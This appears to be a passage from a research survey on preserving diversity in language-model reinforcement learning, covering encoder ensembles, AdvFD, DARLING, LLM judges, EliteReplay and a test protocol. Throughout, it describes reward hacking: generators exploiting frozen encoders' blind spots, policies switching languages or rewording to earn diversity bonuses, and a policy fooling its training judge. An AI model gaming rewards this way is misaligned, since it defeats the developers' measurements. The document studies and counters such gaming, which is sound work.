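If a developer joins the embeddings of several encoders into one long vector, the squared distance between two outputs is the sum of their squared distances under each encoder. The combination therefore misses a change only if every encoder misses it. How much this helps depends on how different the encoders are. Several paraphrase encoders probably miss mostly the same changes, whereas a style encoder detects changes in style that semantic encoders learn to ignore.

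Chung and colleagues raised both semantic and stylistic diversity by training with a semantic encoder and a style encoder. In reinforcement learning, a policy might instead increase one kind of diversity while reducing the other. Suppose the semantic distance between stories rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while the style distance falls from 0.2 to 0.05. A reward that adds the two distances would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, but one that multiplies them would fall from 0.060 to 0.025. Multiplying therefore discourages this trade-off, but it also leaves almost no reward on prompts that allow little variety of one kind.

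A model could raise its score on a style encoder by varying its punctuation without giving its stories different voices. Adding encoders also doesn't help with kinds of diversity that nobody thought to include.

With images, training on three encoders often improved the scores from three others, but giving one encoder too much weight can make results worse. Gao and colleagues trained the smallest JiT generator with a second copy of Inception-v3, which was already one of the three training encoders. Its FID worsened from 1.00 to 1.62, and the average ratio on the held-out encoders rose slightly, from 8.45 to 8.71. The published averages imply a much larger rise on the three original training encoders, from 2.61 to 13.33. Because the fourth encoder was a duplicate, the experiment provides little evidence about adding a really different one.

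### Subtracting what the answers share

Correct answers to one question can have nearly identical embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 in Fang and colleagues' Game of 24 test. One possible remedy is to subtract the group's average embedding from each answer's embedding, then compute the Vendi Score from the eigenvalues of the resulting covariance matrix, with each eigenvalue divided by the sum of them all. The table shows the effect on three groups of four answers.

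| Cosine similarities among four answers | Ordinary Vendi Score | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.95 | 1.22 | 3.00 |
| Three at 0.95 to each other, the fourth at 0.5 to the rest | 1.78 | 1.57 |
| All 0.5 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

After the subtraction, four near-copies get the highest possible score, and replacing one of them with a clearly different answer lowers it. The adjusted score measures how evenly the remaining variation spreads over different directions, but dividing by the sum removes the total amount of variation. A developer would have to track that amount separately, and for embeddings of length 1 it is proportional to the mean pairwise distance.

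The subtraction also doesn't change which differences count most. In the earlier example with invented weights, shared scaffolding contributed 0.6 to the similarity of two solutions, wording 0.3 and approach 0.1. Removing the scaffolding and rescaling the rest gives wording a weight of 0.75 and approach 0.25, so new wording still adds three times as much to the score as a new approach. If every solution in the group uses the same approach, the average includes it, so subtracting the average removes the approach along with the restated question and leaves only the wording to score. Averaging over a large, varied collection of answers to the same question would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't correct the weights.

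### An encoder that keeps learning

A generator can exploit a frozen encoder because the encoder's blind directions never change. AdvFD, the method that Gao and colleagues propose against Fréchet hacking, keeps the three frozen encoders and adds one that learns during training. The added encoder starts as a copy of Inception-v3, and training alternates between two steps:

1. The encoders stay fixed while the generator learns to reduce the Fréchet distance between its images and real ones under all four.
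2. The generator stays fixed while the added encoder learns to increase the distance between real and generated images.

The second step looks for differences the generator hasn't yet removed. As in a GAN, an artifact that isn't penalized at one point in training may be penalized later. But a GAN's discriminator scores each image, while AdvFD compares the means and covariances of embeddings produced by its encoder.

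The added encoder could cheat by making its numbers larger. If it multiplies every feature by $c$, the Fréchet distance grows by a factor of $c^2$, although the encoder has found no new difference between the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features:

$$\bar\psi(x)=\bigl(\psi(x)-\mu\bigr)\,(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the real images' embeddings, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for stability. With a single feature, whitening subtracts the real images' mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and the generated ones 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between the means is 0.25. Doubling the feature raises this distance to 1, but whitening divides the feature by its new standard deviation of 2, which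 brings the distance back to 0.25.

Whitening was essential. With the smallest JiT model, the average ratio on the three held-out encoders, where real validation images score 1, was 6.03 with whitening and 40.54 without it. The next table uses the same average ratio to compare AdvFD with training on the three frozen encoders alone.

| Generator | Frozen encoders only | AdvFD |
|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 8.45 | 6.03 |
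| JiT-L | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-B | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| pMF-L | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 2.69 | 2.50 |

The ratio fell by 29% to 41% for the JiT models but by at most 7% for the pMF models. A gap also remained between the encoders used in training and the held-out ones. For JiT-L, the published averages imply a ratio of 0.82 on the three frozen training encoders, which means they measured its images as closer to the training set than real validation images are. The held-out encoders measured its images as 3.2 times as far from the training set as the validation images. The method is also sensitive to the added encoder's weight, since doubling it from its best value erased nearly all of the improvement in the six-encoder average.

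The Fréchet distance combines quality and variety, so these gains could come from cleaner images alone. AdvFD also needs a large set of real examples, which developers seldom have for open-ended text. Without them, an adversarial encoder for a diversity score would have to be trained to represent the responses as similar, which it could do trivially by mapping every text to the same vector. Whitening could prevent this only if the developer had a varied collection of reference texts.

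### Counting classes instead of distances

A diversity score based on embedding distance rewards every small movement, so a policy can always gain a little by rewording an answer. A score based on classes of equivalent responses gives no credit for differences within a class. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in DARLING, which uses a classifier to label pairs of responses as equivalent or not.

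DARLING uses a trained classifier to group equivalent responses, then gives each response a diversity value equal to the share of the other responses that are outside its group. For example, if two of four programming jokes use the double meaning of "bug", each of those two gets 2/3 because it differs from two of the other three, and the remaining jokes get 1. DARLING then multiplies this value by the quality reward. The classifier was trained on human judgments of responses to 1,000 prompts, and it agreed with people on 78% of another 100 pairs.

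The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B after training on general requests. The number of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model gives different answers to the same prompt. The win rate measures quality, as judged by a language model on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality reward only | 2.28 | 52.6% |
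| Quality times unique four-word sequences | 3.59 | 53.8% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| DARLING with standardized rewards | 3.35 | 51.6% |

The learned classes preserved much more variety than the lexical reward did, with no loss of quality. The last row shows DARLING with one change, GRPO's usual division of rewards by their standard deviation, which removed most of the benefit. Li and colleagues explain that dividing this way magnifies noise when the responses in a group have similar rewards.

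NoveltyBench isn't an independent check on this result. It counts distinct answers with a different classifier from the reward's, but both were trained on the same collection of human judgments. If the annotators tended to overlook something, such as a shared tone, the reward and the test could both miss it.

In one published example, a user asks for one website to check for a leather wallet and says they don't need to hear the whole thought process. The original Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, which is a real improvement. However, every answer now included a long justification that the user had asked not to hear, and all four had the same structure, naming a brand and then listing product and website features. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because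 the reasons differ, but a user who wanted only a name would probably disagree.

For competition mathematics, they trained a second classifier on labels from Llama 3.3 70B, which was instructed to count two solutions as different if they shared a general approach but differed in important intermediate steps. The classifier therefore doesn't measure approach-level diversity in Lee and colleagues' sense. Across four benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 61.0% of problems within 128 attempts, compared with 53.4% for ordinary GRPO. With the lexical reward, the model solved 54.5% and its single-attempt accuracy fell below GRPO's, because the policy often earned its bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

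### A language model as the judge

A language model can apply a written definition of an approach to whole solutions, which no encoder does. Lee and colleagues therefore tried their own evaluation method as a training reward. For each problem, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B grouped the policy's correct solutions by approach. GPT-5.2 was held out of training and served as the judge, using the same definition.

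A solution's diversity reward depended on the number $n$ of solutions in its group. Lee and colleagues tried three formulas:

- square root: $1/\sqrt{n}$
- smoothed square root: $\sqrt{3/(n+2)}$
- linear: $1/n$

A solution with an approach of its own earns 1 under all three formulas. If all eight solutions to a problem share an approach, each earns 0.35 under the square-root formula, 0.55 under the smoothed one and 0.13 under the linear one. The square-root formula also rewards an even split between approaches. Two approaches with four solutions each earn 4.00 in total, while a split of seven and one earns 3.65. Under the linear formula, both splits earn 2, because the rewards for each approach always add up to 1. The smoothed formula allows for the small sample, since an approach may appear only once among eight solutions by chance.

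The researchers used each reward in the DIVER training program to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH. The table gives accuracy on OlympiadBench and approach coverage, the expected number of approaches in 16 correct solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, held-out judge | Coverage, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15.2% | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.786 | 1.702 |
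| Square root | 29.7% | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed square root | 29.4% | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| Linear | 29.5% | 1.492 | 1.708 |

According to the held-out judge, GPT-5.2, all three rewards left the model with fewer approaches than plain GRPO did. With the square-root formula, coverage fell 38% from the base model when measured by GPT-5.2, but only 18% when measured by Qwen, the training judge. GPT-5.2 found more approaches than Qwen in the base and GRPO models, but fewer in all three models trained on Qwen's judgments.

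Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to produce solutions that only the training judge rates as distinct. Using a judge instead of an encoder therefore replaces one blind spot with another. An encoder can overvalue new notation because notation changes the embedding, while a judge might treat a familiar calculation as a new approach because it has a new name. If a judge makes such a mistake consistently, training can reinforce whatever triggers it.

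The loss of approaches didn't show up in accuracy, since all three models were slightly more accurate than the GRPO model. The number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts also stayed close to GRPO's. That number measures a useful outcome, but it didn't reveal the loss either.

The evidence is not conclusive. Each formula had only one training run, on one small model. GRPO's coverage over three seeds averaged 1.707 with a standard deviation of 0.091, which puts the three judge-trained models 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations below that average. The gap between the judges' counts also shrank under plain GRPO, from 0.27 to 0.08, so training on the judge can't be the only cause of the shift. Two judges can also disagree about a model trained on neither of them. GPT-5.2 counted 1.519 approaches for the version of DIVER that rewards textual difference, while Claude Sonnet 5 counted 1.756.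 Human labels for solutions from the judge-trained models would settle how many approaches really disappeared.

### Strategies read from the solution's structure

For programs and database queries, software can identify a strategy without a learned judge. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) studies models that translate questions into SQL database queries. It parses each query into a tree and derives a description of the query's structure. For example, combining two tables counts as a different strategy from filtering one table with the results of a second, inner query. The description ignores superficial choices such as the short names given to tables. The same query always gets the same description, so the policy can't gain from persuasive wording.

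They use these descriptions to evaluate models, not to reward them. Their training method, EliteReplay, preserves variety with a fixed archive of correct solutions. Before training, they ask the base model for queries that follow approaches missing from the archive and keep at most one correct query of each type per question. This produced 72,000 candidates for 1,000 questions, from which they chose 1,500 queries. GRPO then runs as usual, except that part of the loss, weighted at 5%, trains the model to reproduce queries from the archive.

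The table shows results on BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, with a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Solved within 128 attempts | Distinct correct strategies in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary base-model solutions | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 74.8% | 9.1 |

Replay accounts for most of the gain, and the search for unusual solutions adds to it. Fine-tuning on the archive beforehand had almost no lasting effect, so the model had to keep seeing the alternatives during reinforcement learning. However, EliteReplay solved 52.5% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 56.9% for the version that was fine-tuned on the archive and then trained using GRPO without replay.

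Moussa and colleagues also trained a model with SetPO, whose diversity reward comes from a frozen text encoder, so their experiment is a rare test of an embedding target against a measure of strategy that uses no encoder. On BIRD questions where the base model had at least two correct strategies, EliteReplay kept 62% of them. SetPO and the other comparison methods, including plain GRPO, kept 34% to 39%.

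SetPO preserved some useful variety. On questions with two valid readings, 16 samples from the SetPO model covered both readings 6.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% for GRPO and 16.3% for the base model. The embedding reward thus recovered less than a third of the coverage GRPO had lost. Moussa and colleagues compare the methods by strategy, not embedding score, so we can't tell whether SetPO's reward stayed high as strategies disappeared. SetPO's diversity bonus also had a low weight.

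The structural descriptions also have weaknesses. In one published example, a query finds the football team that scored the most away goals by selecting matches with the maximum number. Another query does the same, then sorts the results and keeps the first. Moussa and colleagues list these as separate strategies, although the second mostly adds a clause. If the descriptions became a reward, a policy could earn it by adding such clauses. The archive search also uses many of the same structural features as the evaluation, including joins and subqueries, which may favour EliteReplay. The questions with two readings are a more independent check because they test whether the queries return the right results. With 128 samples, EliteReplay covered both readings for 27.0% of these questions, while the best comparison method reached 14.2%.

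### Preserving variety without a score

EliteReplay protects a known set of alternatives and gives the policy no diversity score to exploit. However, it doesn't protect solutions missing from the archive, and it requires a way to check which solutions are correct. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) presents a different method that also works for stories.

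They separate what a response is about from how the model writes it. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $z$ a short description of its content, the target distribution is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor, $R$, determines the subject of a response and should keep the breadth of the pretraining data. The second, $Q$, turns that plan into a good response and should come from post-training. During pretraining, each document follows an annotation of its topic, domain, action and named entities. Supervised fine-tuning examples also contain annotations, but the loss ignores the annotation tokens, so training doesn't directly teach the model to produce the narrower subjects of the fine-tuning data more often. At inference, the model first writes an annotation and then a response to match.

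Springer and colleagues asked their models for stories, had a language model label attributes such as location, genre and the main character's name, and calculated the entropy of the labels. At 2.5 billion parameters, annotation-anchored training closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. With more training examples, ordinary fine-tuning produced less diverse output, while annotation-anchored training produced more diverse output.

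This method doesn't protect kinds of variety that the annotations leave out. If they record topic and characters but not style, fine-tuning can still give every story the same voice. The evaluation covers attributes close to those in the annotations, so it is more likely to detect the variety that the method protects than other kinds. Ignoring the annotation tokens in the loss also doesn't keep the model's choice of subject fixed, because the same weights produce the annotation and the response. The annotations have to be in the pretraining data, so a developer can't simply apply the method to a finished model.

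An option that takes fewer resources is to teach a model several ways to solve each problem before reinforcement learning begins. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prompted a small Llama model with different problem-solving heuristics, such as working backwards, and fine-tuned it on up to 64 correct solutions per question. Their data had a Vendi Score of 13.81, compared with 10.95 for solutions from a stronger teacher model. After reinforcement learning, the models solved 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points more problems within 64 attempts than models that had skipped this fine-tuning.

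In RRV and colleagues' experiment, the Vendi Score describes the training data, and success within 64 attempts doesn't measure the number of strategies, so neither result shows that the different methods remained in the final models. EliteReplay gives reason to doubt that they did, because fine-tuning on varied SQL solutions before GRPO left no more strategies than GRPO alone. The two experiments differ in task, model and amount of data, so counting the approaches in RRV and colleagues' final models would show whether the same happens in mathematics.

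### A test protocol

All these remedies need a test separate from the target. The following protocol combines the most informative parts of the experiments, using a model that writes short stories as the example.

1. Name the axes before training. For stories, these might be plot, setting, narrative voice and the attitude towards the main character. Define what counts as a difference on each axis and what doesn't, then check that two people usually agree when they apply the definitions to the same pairs of stories.

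2. Keep at least one measure per axis out of training. It should come from a different model family and, if it is a trained classifier, from different human labels. Test it on pairs that isolate the axis, such as one plot with new characters and the same characters in a new plot. A measure that finds the first pair more different can't check for variety of plot.

3. Train suitable comparison models. These should include one with the same quality reward and no diversity reward, and every version should have several random seeds. Otherwise, a loss that ordinary post-training causes might look like an effect of the diversity target, or the reverse.

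4. Track the target and the held-out measures together throughout training. Plot each as a change from its own starting value, because different encoders and judges use different scales. A target that rises or holds steady while a held-out measure falls is a warning sign. If developers use a held-out measure to choose the best checkpoint, it has become part of the selection process, and they need another for the final test. This need not be expensive. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 per model to have GPT-5.2 sort up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems.

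5. Split any gain into variation within classes and variation between them. If $\bar e$ is the average of all embeddings and $\bar e_{c(i)}$ is the average for the class of output $i$, then $\frac1n\sum_i\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2=\frac1n\sum_i\lVert e_i-\bar e_{c(i)}\rVert^2+\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\bar e_{c(i)}-\bar e\rVert^2$. Suppose the total rises from 0.20 to 0.26, while the part within plots rises from 0.12 to 0.23 and the part between plots falls from 0.08 to 0.03. The stories are then further apart on average, but their plots have become more alike. The number of plots and their shares belong next to these figures, because the second part can also grow when two existing plots move further apart.

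6. Sample beyond the training groups. Large samples for a few prompts can reveal rare plots that groups of eight usually miss. Comparing stories from different prompts can reveal a plot that the model uses everywhere.

7. Have people check the trained model's outputs. They should see small sets of complete stories without knowing which model wrote them, and judge one named axis at a time, for instance by counting the different plots. They should also label some pairs of stories so that developers can test the automatic measures again. Lee and colleagues' human labels came from solutions by base models, and a judge that agrees with people on those may be much less reliable on the outputs of a policy that has learned to earn a diversity reward.
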